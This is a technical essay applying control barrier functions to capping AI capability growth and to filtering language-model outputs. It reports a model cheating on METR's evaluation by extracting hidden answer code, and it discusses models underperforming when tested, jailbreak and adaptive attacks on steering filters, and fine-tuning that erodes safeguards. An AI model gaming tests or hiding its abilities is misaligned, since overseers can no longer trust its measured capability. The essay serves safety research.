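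*Safety Under State Uncertainty* proposes a robust CBF that a designer can build without knowing ε. Small errors leave the original set invariant, and larger ones make a bigger set invariant. A throttle can provide only part of this guarantee, since it cannot reverse an overshoot. If growth stops at a reading of 155, capability ends at or below 155 + ε, which is 163 if ε is 8. The proof that a robust CBF exists whenever an ordinary one does also assumes unlimited control inputs.

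Measurement-robust filters have worked on robots. Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway that estimated its position and tilt from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled pictures. The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary filter but stayed inside with a measurement-robust filter that assumed an error of at most ε = 0.2. The error reached 0.201 in one of the two runs, so 0.2 was an estimate of the limit and not a proved one. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested the approach on a physical Segway with a stereo camera.

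The labels for those 800 pictures came from a second instrument, a motion sensor. Nobody has a second instrument that reads true capability. Dean and colleagues also model the error at a given state as at most

L · γ + σ / √n,

where n is the number of training examples within a distance γ of that state, and L and σ are constants. For a developer about to exceed every earlier system, n is zero unless γ is large enough to reach older models. If the nearest of these is 10 points lower, the first term is at least 10L. The error limit is therefore weakest at the frontier, where the certificate needs it most.

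### How large the error is

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and scoring them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

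The scoring rule also affects how the model ranks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a score of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. Changing the scoring rule therefore does more than rescale the results, which would preserve the ranking.

The next table converts such gaps to index points, using the rough equivalence of 5 points to one doubling of the horizon. In the first three rows, ε is the distance from the central estimate to the top of the published range. In the last two, it is the distance from 11.3 hours to each of the other two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The second row uses an earlier evaluation, in which METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

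| Source of ε | ε, index points | Growth allowed at a reading of 150 | Growth must stop at a reading of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 | 0.74 points a month | 157.4 |
| METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5.6 | 0.44 points a month | 154.4 |
| METR's range for GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure | 9.1 | 0.09 points a month | 150.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 13.3 | none | 146.7 |
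| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as success | over 22.9 | none | below 137.1 |

The conversion is crude, especially above 16 hours, where METR's tasks are unreliable. But even in the third row, which uses METR's standard scoring, a developer 10 points below the bound is allowed almost no growth.

Changing the harness, the software through which a model takes a test, can matter as much as changing the scoring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a spending cap that allowed the standard run would also have allowed this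 one.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. Two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its explanation.

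ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fairer comparison between companies, because every model gets the same interface. A certificate must instead use the higher score, because the bound applies to whatever the system can do. A score of 99.9% is also so close to the maximum that a much more capable system would score almost the same, and the test can no longer support any finite ε.

### Why a test gives only a lower limit

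Let I be the best result anyone could get from a system with any prompt, any tools and any amount of inference compute, and let M be the best result among the combinations that a test tries. A genuine success proves that the system can do the task, but a failure proves only that this attempt did not work. So M is at most I, and a certificate also needs an upper bound on I.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a provider's evaluation a lower bound on capability, which outsiders with a better harness or more compute can exceed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on some tasks for AI agents, how testers drew out a model's abilities mattered much more than which version they tested. A model may also perform below its ability when tested, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that behavioural tests give no upper limit on its ability unless the model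 cooperates.

Testing harder until the score levels off does not establish an upper limit, because a different kind of improvement can still raise the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as reasoning time grows. With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% at the three higher settings. An analyst who extended this series would hardly have predicted the 99.9% reached with the other harness, which gave a score of at least 96.7% at every setting, even with no reasoning effort.

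If I means only what people currently get from the system, these later gains count as growth in I rather than measurement error. The throttle does not limit this growth, which uses up the same headroom. Fine-tuning can add further gains by changing the model itself. A developer that keeps the weights private can at least watch how people use the model and withdraw it. Once the developer publishes the weights, its earlier estimate of ε has to cover everything that anyone will later try.

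Tests can also overstate capability. Training data may contain the answers, and benchmark skill may not carry over to practical work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. An overstated reading does not weaken the certificate's safety guarantee, but it makes the developer stop capability growth too early.

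Jafari and colleagues model measurement error as noise that averages to zero, which repeated tests can reduce. If single readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the mean of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. But if a weak harness makes every reading 5 points too low, averaging does not remove that error. Their protocol fixes the prompts, which makes readings comparable over time but also preserves any shortfall those prompts cause.

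### One number or many skills

A bound on an average allows one skill to become very strong. On the logarithmic scale of Jafari and colleagues, with ten equally weighted benchmarks and a bound of 0.5, the loss on one benchmark can fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, while the other nine stay the same. With 100 benchmarks, the factor is e⁵⁰. Adding benchmarks broadens the average but weakens the limit on each skill. If the benchmarks don't measure the dangerous skill, the bound does not limit it.

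The alternative is a separate bound for each skill, in which case the strictest one limits the throttle. Suppose the readings are 150 for coding, 156 for cyberattacks and 140 for biology, each bound is 160, and each ε is 3. The usable headrooms are then 7, 1 and 17 points. With α(h) = 0.1h and all three skills growing at up to 1.25 points a month, the cyberattack bound limits the throttle to 0.08, while the coding bound alone would allow 0.56.

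Dean and colleagues impose two constraints at once, one for each direction in which the Segway can tip. Upper bounds on skills are easier to combine than most constraints because closing the throttle satisfies all of them, provided that it stops all growth and no usable headroom is already negative. A developer that wants to slow only cyber skills needs a separate throttle for them and must prove that training on other tasks, such as coding, does not also improve cyber skills.

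More skills also mean more chances for an error limit to be wrong. If each of 20 limits has an independent 5% chance of being too small, the chance that at least one is too small is 64%. To keep that chance at or below 5% without assuming independence, each limit can have only a 0.25% chance of being too small. For normally distributed errors, this raises the margin from 1.64 to 2.81 standard deviations, which would raise an ε of 2.6 points to about 4.5.

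The skills that the bound covers also affect how to interpret the cheating in METR's tests. Extracting hidden source code is a failure at the software task, but it is evidence of skill at getting around restrictions, so it might have to count as a success if the bound is on cyber skills.

### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds. A threshold usually determines only when a developer must add safeguards, as OpenAI's "critical" cyber level did for Astra. The states below such a threshold are therefore not an invariant set, and the framework does not require them to be, even though the threshold looks like a value of Ī.

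The evidence also differs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which the developer tests a model in depth if preliminary tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". This rule suits a certificate because it puts the burden of proof on showing that the model lacks the capability. In the in-depth tests, the developer uses better prompts, fine-tuning and tools to avoid underestimating the model. The assessment gives the framework 50% on this criterion because the developer does not explain why its tests are thorough enough or link them to the efforts of likely attackers. Without that link, the tests cannot be used to set a value for ε.

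METR concluded, without a usable measurement, that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "critical" level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable evidence for a judgement about one model, but a certificate cannot rest on the trend because it must hold even if capability growth departs from that trend.

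A threshold could still serve as part of a certificate if reaching it required the developer to slow down. It would have to lie below the bound by ε plus the stopping distance, which was 11.6 points in the earlier braking example. With a bound of 160, the threshold would be a reading of 145.8 for an ε of 2.6, and 139.3 for an ε of 9.1. Most of the work in setting such a threshold is finding ε and the stopping distance.

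### Where an upper limit could come from

A developer could avoid capability tests by limiting a proxy P that is easier to measure. This works if somebody proves that capability I is at most g(P), where g is a known increasing function. Keeping P at or below the level where g reaches 160 then keeps I at or below 160. A correlation between P and I is not enough, because a single system with I above g(P) breaks the guarantee. Training compute is the obvious proxy, but better algorithms keep raising the capability that a given amount of compute can produce.

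*LLM Capability Limits* (2026) suggests using test results to bound performance on untested tasks. It describes a model's capabilities as a geometric region, with each benchmark measuring how far the region extends in one direction. An inner region contains the abilities already observed, and better prompting enlarges it. The gap between this region and an outer one, meant to contain all of the model's capabilities, gives a range for untested objectives. The outer region is valid only if each measurement equals or exceeds the model's true maximum in its direction, which ordinary benchmark scores do not ensure.

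Physical resources offer limits of the right kind, but the ceiling that Jafari and colleagues propose depends on σ_eff, the most capability that one processed bit can add. Their error formula for the power limit adds up the uncertainties in power, temperature, cooling and electrical efficiency but leaves out σ_eff. If the true σ_eff is twice the assumed value, growth can be twice the supposed maximum. Finding a safe value for σ_eff requires an upper limit on what any algorithm could achieve with the same hardware, which is at least as hard to find as an upper limit on what any prompt could achieve with the same model.

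A large safety margin needs no such theory, but it stops growth well below the bound. With the largest ε in the table, 22.9 points, growth under a bound of 160 would have to stop at 137.1, roughly the level of OpenAI's o1-mini. The developer would give up 18 months of growth at 1.25 points a month. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* reports a similar effect in a simulated robot. When the designers allowed for much larger errors than occurred, the robot stayed near the middle of its corridor instead of following its planned path.

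A probabilistic guarantee would let the developer use a smaller margin by accepting a known risk. If the chance that ε is ever too small is at most 5% over 60 months, and the earlier stochastic certificate gives at most a 13% chance of a crossing when ε is large enough, the total risk is at most 18%. The 5% is hard to justify. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol under its standard scoring ran from 5 to 40 hours, and both alternative estimates, 71 hours and over 270 hours, lie outside it. The interval covers random variation under one scoring rule but not uncertainty about which rule is right.

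Developers could gather better evidence by retesting old models with the newest tools and recording how far each original reading fell below the new one. If they had 19 such shortfalls and the next model came from the same distribution, the chance that its shortfall would exceed all 19 would be at most 1 in 20. Developers would need to check that assumption for each new generation, since a model that uses tools better may gain more from them than its predecessors did.

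## Neural certificates and filters for language models

Inaccurate tests can lead a developer to misjudge capability, and a certificate learned from examples can also be wrong. Engineers train neural networks as certificates when nobody can find a suitable formula. Since 2024, several groups have used learned barrier functions to control what language models write.

### Training a network to be a certificate

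A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. *Safe Control With Learned Certificates*, a 2023 survey by Dawson, Gao and Fan, reviews the use of networks as certificates, including barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and contraction metrics. Contraction metrics prove that trajectories move closer together.

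Networks can take shapes that polynomials cannot, such as the one that the everywhere condition required for the gradual throttle dI/dt = 0.1 · (160 − I). A single artificial neuron of the common ReLU type, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, has that shape:

B = max(0, I − 160).

The slope of B jumps at 160, but growth there is zero, so B does not increase under either slope.

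The loss has one term for each certificate condition. Let [a]₊ stand for a if a is positive and for zero otherwise, and let m be a small positive margin. The loss is then the sum of three averages:

- [B]₊ over sampled starting states
- [m − B]₊ over sampled forbidden states
- [dB/dt]₊ over samples from the whole region

A loss of zero means that B meets every condition at every sampled state. It does not prove that the system is safe. The running model at full speed has no certificate, yet two ReLU neurons can produce

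B = max(0, (I − 159.2)/0.6) − max(0, (I − 159.8)/0.6),

which is 0 up to 159.2, climbs to 1 at 159.8 and stays at 1. If the samples are the whole numbers from 100 to 170, B is 0 at the start, 1 at every forbidden sample, and constant around every sample. The loss is therefore zero. The only violation is between 159.2 and 159.8, where B rises by about 27 a month.

To find such gaps, engineers add a second program that searches for states that violate a condition. It adds these counterexamples to the samples, and training starts again. In this example no certificate exists, so the loop never ends. The program might find 159.5, and retraining could then move the climb to the gap between 159.5 and 160. Later rounds could move it to ever smaller gaps.

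The loop can also run forever even when the system is safe. With the gradual throttle, B = max(0, I − b) is a certificate only if b is exactly 160, because a lower b makes B rise just below 160 and a higher b leaves B at zero just above it. Training is unlikely to find that exact value. If the developer counts only states above 161 as forbidden, any b from 160 to 161 works.

### From a trained network to a proof

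A satisfiability solver can prove that no counterexample exists. It is a program that decides whether any values of the variables meet a list of conditions. The engineer uses it to check whether the region contains a state where dB/dt is positive. If the solver proves that there is no such state, dB/dt is zero or negative everywhere in the region.

ReLU networks suit this method because each neuron is either on or off at a given state, and the network is linear for any fixed on/off pattern. The two-neuron example has three patterns. B is constant when both neurons are off or both are on. When only the first is on, B has a positive slope, and since capability is growing, the solver finds a counterexample. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about a million for 20 neurons and more than 10¹⁹ for 64. Many patterns cannot occur at any state, and solvers save time by excluding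 groups of them at once.

Branch-and-bound instead divides the region into boxes and calculates an upper bound on dB/dt for each one. If the bound is zero or negative, the box needs no further checking. Otherwise, the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part.

This can get stuck in the resource example, where growth uses up a resource R. With k = 0.1 and B = I + R − 160, B's rate of change is 0.1R − 0.1R, which is exactly zero. A crude program that bounds the two terms separately for R from 0 to 50 gets an upper limit of 5. Splitting the range in half lowers the limit to 2.5 on each half. Each further split halves the limit again, but it never reaches zero.

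A certificate with some slack is easier to verify. The function B = I + 1.1R − 160 starts at −5 and falls by 0.01R a month. The crude program can now verify any interval of R whose width is at most a tenth of its lower end, and 42 such intervals cover the range from 1 to 50. The slack vanishes as R approaches zero, so the engineer has to check the remaining states by algebra. Better programs track that both terms contain the same R, which solves the problem here, but their bounds are usually still somewhat loose for networks with many layers.

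The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables. If each of the five variables in Jafari and colleagues' model needed 42 intervals, there would be about 131 million boxes, which may still be manageable. But the internal vectors of the language model Llama2-7B have 4,096 components. Halving the range of each component once gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ boxes, a number with 1,234 digits.

For capability, the main difficulty is therefore the growth equation and not the network. A verified certificate applies only to the F that the verifier used. If real growth can exceed that F by up to e points a month, the verifier has to check

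dB/dt + e · |∂B/∂I| ≤ 0,

and somebody still has to prove the value of e.

### Guarantees from random samples

Random testing takes less work than a full proof. If none of N independent samples violates the certificate's conditions, then with 95% confidence the probability that another sample will is below about 3/N, or 0.3% for 1,000 samples. The engineer has to finalize the certificate before drawing these samples, and the guarantee covers only the distribution they come from.

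A system can be likely to cross the bound even if very few states violate the certificate's condition. Suppose the false certificate above climbs over an interval only 0.006 points wide. If an engineer draws 1,000 capability values evenly from 100 to 170, there is a 92% chance that all of them miss the interval. The engineer could then correctly conclude that fewer than 0.3% of states violate the condition, but every trajectory from 100 passes through that interval on its way to 160.

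Sampling whole trajectories avoids this problem, because each sample is a complete run and a violation is an actual crossing of the bound. The result covers the starting states, disturbances and policies that the engineer sampled, for the length of the runs, but not a new training method that was missing from the samples.

Some safety guarantees use probabilities that describe beliefs about the system. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) simulate a car on roads with unknown friction. A language model turns the driver's instructions into a safe set, and an estimator maintains a probability distribution over the unknown conditions. They prove that their method keeps the probability of long-term safety, averaged over that distribution, above a chosen level. If a developer applied this method to AI capability and set the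 level at 90%, it could meet the requirement by being 90% confident that capability grows slowly enough to stay below the bound. If growth were in fact fast, capability could still be certain to cross the bound.

The choice of distribution is especially important for language models because an attacker looks for prompts on which the filter fails, and these may not be among the prompts that testers chose.

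### Filtering the next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a selection rule picks one. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) treats this process as a discrete-time control system. The state is the text so far, and the input is the list of probabilities, which a filter may change.

For h they use a smaller language model, RoBERTa, which scores how positive, neutral and negative a text is. The function h is the positive score minus the larger of the other two, so it is above zero when the text is mainly positive. The filter tries each candidate token and sets its probability to zero unless the extended text satisfies

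h(new text) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(old text).

This is the same discrete condition that limited releases earlier, and γ is again the largest fraction of the headroom that one step may use. If h is 0.5 and γ is 0.3, the next token must leave h at 0.35 or more, so the filter blocks a token that would lower h to 0.3, even though the text would still be positive.

The filter then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, prove that this is the smallest change that meets the condition, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two distributions. The solution exists only if at least one token passes, which a trained classifier's score does not guarantee.

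Miyaoka and Inoue tested whether the filter could give text written by Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, a positive tone. They compared γ = 0.3, γ = 0.8, γ = 1 and no filter. With γ = 1, the filter blocks only tokens that would make h negative. They report that the barrier condition achieved the positive tone with fewer interventions. Because the experiment targeted only tone, it did not test whether the filter prevents harm.

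RoBERTa learned to score complete texts, but the filter applies it to unfinished ones, so a sentence that begins with criticism and ends with praise may fail the check halfway through. The 2025 paper therefore adds a version that generates several tokens at once and checks h only at the end of each block. This allows such sentences, but h can be negative within a block.

### Steering the internal state

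Other methods intervene before the model calculates the probabilities. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden state, a vector that the model computes for each token at an intermediate layer, here layer 20. Its method, BarrierSteer, trains a five-layer network as h, with positive values for hidden states from safe responses and negative values for those from unsafe ones. The labels apply to whole responses, so a harmless opening sentence counts as unsafe if the rest of the response is harmful.

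Tran and colleagues' training loss has terms for the safe and unsafe states but none for the rate of change. They can omit that term because they assume the dynamics dz/dt = u, where z is the hidden state, so the filter can move z in any direction by any amount. Some u then satisfies the CBF inequality wherever the gradient of h is nonzero. A real language model does not follow these dynamics, and they use them only as an approximation for one token at a time.

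When h is negative, the filter replaces the model's change in z with the closest change that satisfies the inequality with α(h) = 0.01h. If the hidden state was already unsafe, the violation has to shrink by only about 1% per token, so halving it could take 69 tokens under the approximation.

Tran and colleagues tested four models on harmful requests not used in training. They trained the filter on examples from nine attack methods and used an adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model, only for testing. The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer.

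| Model | Success of the nine attacks | Success of the adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | Correct on school mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

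The filter stopped nearly all the attacks it was trained on, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma, though results varied widely between runs. General knowledge scores fell by less than two points on every model, but Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost half. Three other steering methods lowered that score by about as much, so the loss is not specific to barrier functions.

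Stronger steering stops more attacks but makes the model less useful. On Qwen, raising the factor in α(h) from 0.01 to 1 reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 24.8% to 2.7%. The model then refused 77% of harmless prompts, and its general knowledge score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

BarrierSteer can also combine several learned functions h₁, h₂ and so on into one:

H = −(1/κ) · ln(e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂) + …).

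H never exceeds the lowest score, so if H ≥ 0, every score is at least zero. This condition is somewhat stricter than necessary. With 14 equal scores and κ = 100, H is 0.026 below each of them. Tran and colleagues trained one function for each of 14 categories of harm and applied them together to Qwen. Harmful responses fell from 22.8% to 0.9%, compared with an average of 4.7% when they used the functions one at a time. A correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, while the closest earlier method takes at least 140.

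### Controlling only the first token

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) gives a proof for a simplified model of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Each token is a vector that changes as it passes through the layers, and the paper treats network depth as time. The state consists of all the token vectors. The function h is a threshold minus the toxicity score of the last token, the one that determines the next word.

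They add a token in front of the prompt and assume that a controller can move its vector freely at every layer. This token influences the last token only through attention, which lets tokens exchange information. The input therefore changes the last token's speed first and its toxicity afterwards, so h has relative degree two, as does the headroom of a developer that controls only its compute purchases.

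Their main theorem shows that h is a valid second-order CBF if the toxicity score has a nonzero gradient outside the interior of the safe set and the first token can push the last one in every direction. They prove that the second condition holds at any given state for almost every choice of weights. They report no experiments and leave the design of the controller to others.

A condition that holds at each state for almost every choice of weights can still fail at some states for a particular model. Suppose the controller's influence were a − s, where a is a weight and s describes the state. At any given state, the influence is zero only if a = s, but a model with a = 0.4 loses all influence when s reaches 0.4. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that an engineer therefore has to check the condition for the actual weights,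 over every state the guarantee is meant to cover.

Singh and colleagues use the same simplified transformer but keep h above a positive margin ε. They use the function

V = ln(h/(h − ε)),

which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. Whenever h is below a target level, the controller has to bring V back towards its value at that target. With their settings, ε = 0.1 and a target of 0.3, h must rise by at least 0.115 per unit of time when it is at 0.2. An ordinary CBF would still let it fall.

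Singh and colleagues simulated a transformer with only two tokens. In 150 trials without disturbances, the median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.34 with their filter, compared with 0.08 with the earlier CBF filter. No trial crossed the threshold with either filter, but 1.3% of the trials violated the margin that the theorem guarantees. They suspect this is because the simulation updates the control at intervals while the theorem assumes continuous updates, but they have not confirmed it. Their filter's average control effort was 24.2, compared with 0.43 for the earlier filter.

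Disturbances of size 0.1, chosen to do the most damage, took the ordinary filter past the threshold in 55% of trials and the new filter in 18%. At size 0.2, the figures were 78% and 65%. The guarantee also does not cover prompts that start too close to the margin or approach it too fast, and an attacker can choose such prompts.

### A proof about a score

Each of these methods aims to keep a score above zero. Whether a positive score means the text is harmless depends entirely on the classifier. Suppose a classifier wrongly passes 2% of harmful texts and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If 1% of a model's draft answers are harmful, only about 0.02% of the answers that pass are harmful.

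If an attacker's prompt makes 99% of drafts harmful, 198 harmful and 99 harmless drafts out of every 10,000 pass. A system that keeps drafting until an answer passes would therefore give a harmful answer two times out of three, even though h is above zero for every answer it gives. A system that makes one draft and refuses if it fails would do better, but an attacker who can try 100 times would still have about an 86% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

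Researchers developing these methods acknowledge this dependence. Miyaoka and Inoue say it is challenging to build a function that perfectly separates desirable from undesirable texts. Tran and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if the learned function captures the intended safety property, and that it applies to hidden states and gives no strict worst-case guarantee for the text. They also measure harm with a classifier, so a harmful text that misled both this classifier and the learned function would count as a success for the filter. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models.

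Singh and colleagues show how to handle the error introduced by replacing a toxicity classifier with a smooth copy. If the copy never differs from the original by more than 0.04, a filter that keeps a margin of 0.1 on the copy leaves a margin of at least 0.06 on the original. A measurement-robust filter makes the same subtraction for capability. The method would extend to real harm only if somebody could quantify harm and prove a limit on the classifier's error, including for texts that an attacker has optimised.

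### Why an output filter does not bound capability

*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes output filters as external controllers that leave a network's weights unchanged. A filter does not lower *I*, the best result anyone could get from the weights, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter.

A filter can lower I if I measures only what people get through the filtered service. Qwen's mathematics score fell in this way from 24.9% to 13.0%, though the drop was unintended. Switching off the filter would restore the original score.

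Replacing the toxicity score with the headroom Ī − I would not make these methods bound capability. The weights do not change while a model writes an answer, so the headroom stays constant from one token to the next. Any token satisfies the CBF inequality if the headroom is positive, and no token can correct the headroom if it is negative. A filter on capability has to act on training and better tools instead, and its h would be the headroom after allowing for measurement error, Ī − M − ε.

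A filter on answers could instead limit how much capability people use. Its h might be the bound minus the difficulty of the hardest task that an answer completes. If difficulty is measured in human working time and the bound is 160 minutes, the filter would block a complete solution to a 300-minute task. The classifier would have to give an upper limit on difficulty, since an underestimate could let the solution through. A user could also split the task into three 100-minute parts, all of which would pass. To prevent this, the state would have to include all the user's earlier requests, from every account. The filter would also have to cover every copy of the weights, because an unfiltered copy could solve the 300-minute task in one request.

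## Systems that are retrained or change themselves

Unlike an output filter, retraining changes a model's weights and therefore what the model can do. One can apply control theory to training by treating the weights, θ, as the state and the training algorithm as the dynamics. The quantity to limit is then a function of the weights, H(θ), such as the model's score on a test of dangerous skills.

### A barrier condition in training

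Ordinary training approximately follows the gradient flow dθ/dt = −∇f(θ), where f is the training loss. The weights move in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, add a barrier condition. At each moment, their "safe gradient flow" uses the velocity v closest to −∇f that satisfies

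∇H · v ≤ α · (H_max − H),

where H_max is the limit and α a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which H rises, so this is the CBF inequality for the headroom H_max − H.

Suppose a model has two weights, and training on the loss alone would move them at (3, 4) units a month. H rises by 2 points per unit of the first weight and 1 point per unit of the second, so this would raise H by 10 points a month. With 10 points of headroom and α = 0.5, H may rise by at most 5 points a month, so the flow moves the weights at (1, 3) instead. When no headroom is left, the flow moves them at (−1, 2), which keeps H constant while the loss still falls.

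A throttle would have slowed both weights equally and stopped training at the limit. The safe gradient flow removes only as much of the motion as is needed to keep H within the limit. This advantage disappears if H is general capability and the training loss measures much the same thing. When ∇H points in the same direction as −∇f, the flow brings the weights to rest at the limit, as the throttle does.

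Allibhoy and Cortés prove that the permitted set is forward invariant and that weights starting slightly outside it return towards it. Retraining, unlike a throttle, can therefore sometimes correct an overshoot. The proofs assume that f and H have continuous gradients and that the weights move continuously. They also require a condition on the constraints. For a single limit, ∇H must be nonzero on the boundary, as in Nagumo's boundary check. *Accelerated Safe Gradient Flow* (2026) is one example of continuing work on such methods in control theory.

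### When the limit is on a benchmark score

Most of these assumptions fail if H is the percentage of tasks that a model passes. On a test of 200 tasks, the score moves in steps of half a percentage point. At almost every setting of the weights, a tiny change alters no result, so ∇H is zero and the barrier condition permits any velocity. The score then jumps without warning. If the model samples its answers from a probability distribution, its expected score varies smoothly with the weights, but the developer can only estimate that score and its gradient from samples.

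Real training also moves in steps, so the gradient can underestimate how much H rises. If H is the square of a weight and that weight goes from 10 to 11, the predicted rise from the gradient is 20 points, but the actual rise is 21. A model that started exactly 20 points below the limit would exceed it. To rule this out, the developer needs a bound on H's curvature, and nobody has one for a large model's benchmark score.

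A more serious problem would remain even if the score were smooth and measured exactly. Weights that keep the skill but fail the test satisfy the barrier condition just as well as weights that lack the skill. Training under the condition therefore favours any easy way to lower the score, such as refusing to answer the test questions. The proof covers only H, and a test score is only a lower limit on capability I, so the capability could exceed the bound even when the proof holds.

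### Certified regions of weight space

Instead of checking the direction of each step, a developer can mark out a region of weights in advance and forbid training to leave it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected region around the present weights in which every setting meets a chosen requirement, for example at least 90% accuracy on an earlier task. Their method has four steps:

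1. Give each weight an interval of permitted values. Together, the intervals form a box.
2. Calculate limits on the network's outputs that hold for every setting in the box. This costs at most four times as much as running the network once.
3. Enlarge the box as far as possible while the worst case still meets the requirement.
4. During later training, move any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest permitted value.

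The last step makes the box forward invariant by construction. The guarantee holds whatever data or algorithm produced the update, so a developer does not have to predict how the model will be retrained. When there are several requirements, the method uses the settings that lie in all the boxes.

The requirement concerns average performance on all possible inputs, but the calculation uses a sample, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a margin for sampling error. At 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 independent test examples and 1.2 with 10,000. The margin covers only inputs from the same distribution as the sample.

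The boxes get smaller as a network gets deeper, because changes in early layers pass through every later layer. In a chain of ten neurons that each multiply their input by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the output can be anywhere from 0.35 to 2.59 times the original input, and the calculated limits are usually wider than this true range. The early layers of a deep network may therefore end up with almost no room to change.

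The experiments reflect this difficulty. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits in five successive tasks. For photographs they used the larger network ResNet18, but after the first task they retrained only its final layer. *SafeAdapt* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, where the requirement is to avoid actions that a labelling function marks as unsafe.

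A bound on capability would require a maximum score instead of a minimum one. The interval calculation gives limits in both directions, so the same mathematics applies. But the score would have to cover everything a language model can do with any prompt and any tools, over thousands of tokens. No one has calculated such limits for even one fixed setting of the weights.

### What others can train a released model to do

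After a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer decides how they change. The question becomes one of reachability: which capabilities lie within k fine-tuning steps of the published weights? If each step moves the weights by a distance of at most s, then k steps move them by at most k · s. If capability rises by at most L points per unit of distance, then

I after k steps ≤ I now + L · k · s.

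With 10 points of headroom, L = 4 and s = 0.01, capability stays within the bound for 250 steps. The outsider is treated as an opponent who controls the disturbance, so the bound has to hold for every choice of training data. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) states a similar problem for faults in stored weights. The attacker asks whether any setting within a given set drives the network's output into an unsafe region, and the certifier has to show that none does.

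No mathematical rule limits k or s for an outsider. With enough data and computing power, anyone can train the published network into any model that its architecture allows, including one that keeps nothing from the original weights. A certificate for published weights can therefore hold only up to a stated training budget. The useful comparison is with the data and computing power needed to train the same skill from scratch.

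Evidence on safeguards suggests that restoring a capability often takes little fine-tuning. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, earlier studies found that fine-tuning quickly erodes many safeguards, even when users have no harmful intent, and that defences against this erosion failed against more sophisticated attackers. If a safeguard only makes a model refuse, the capability remains in the weights, and fine-tuning just makes it accessible again. Other training tries to remove the capability itself, but a low test score afterwards is not enough to tell whether the capability is gone or would return after a few more training steps.

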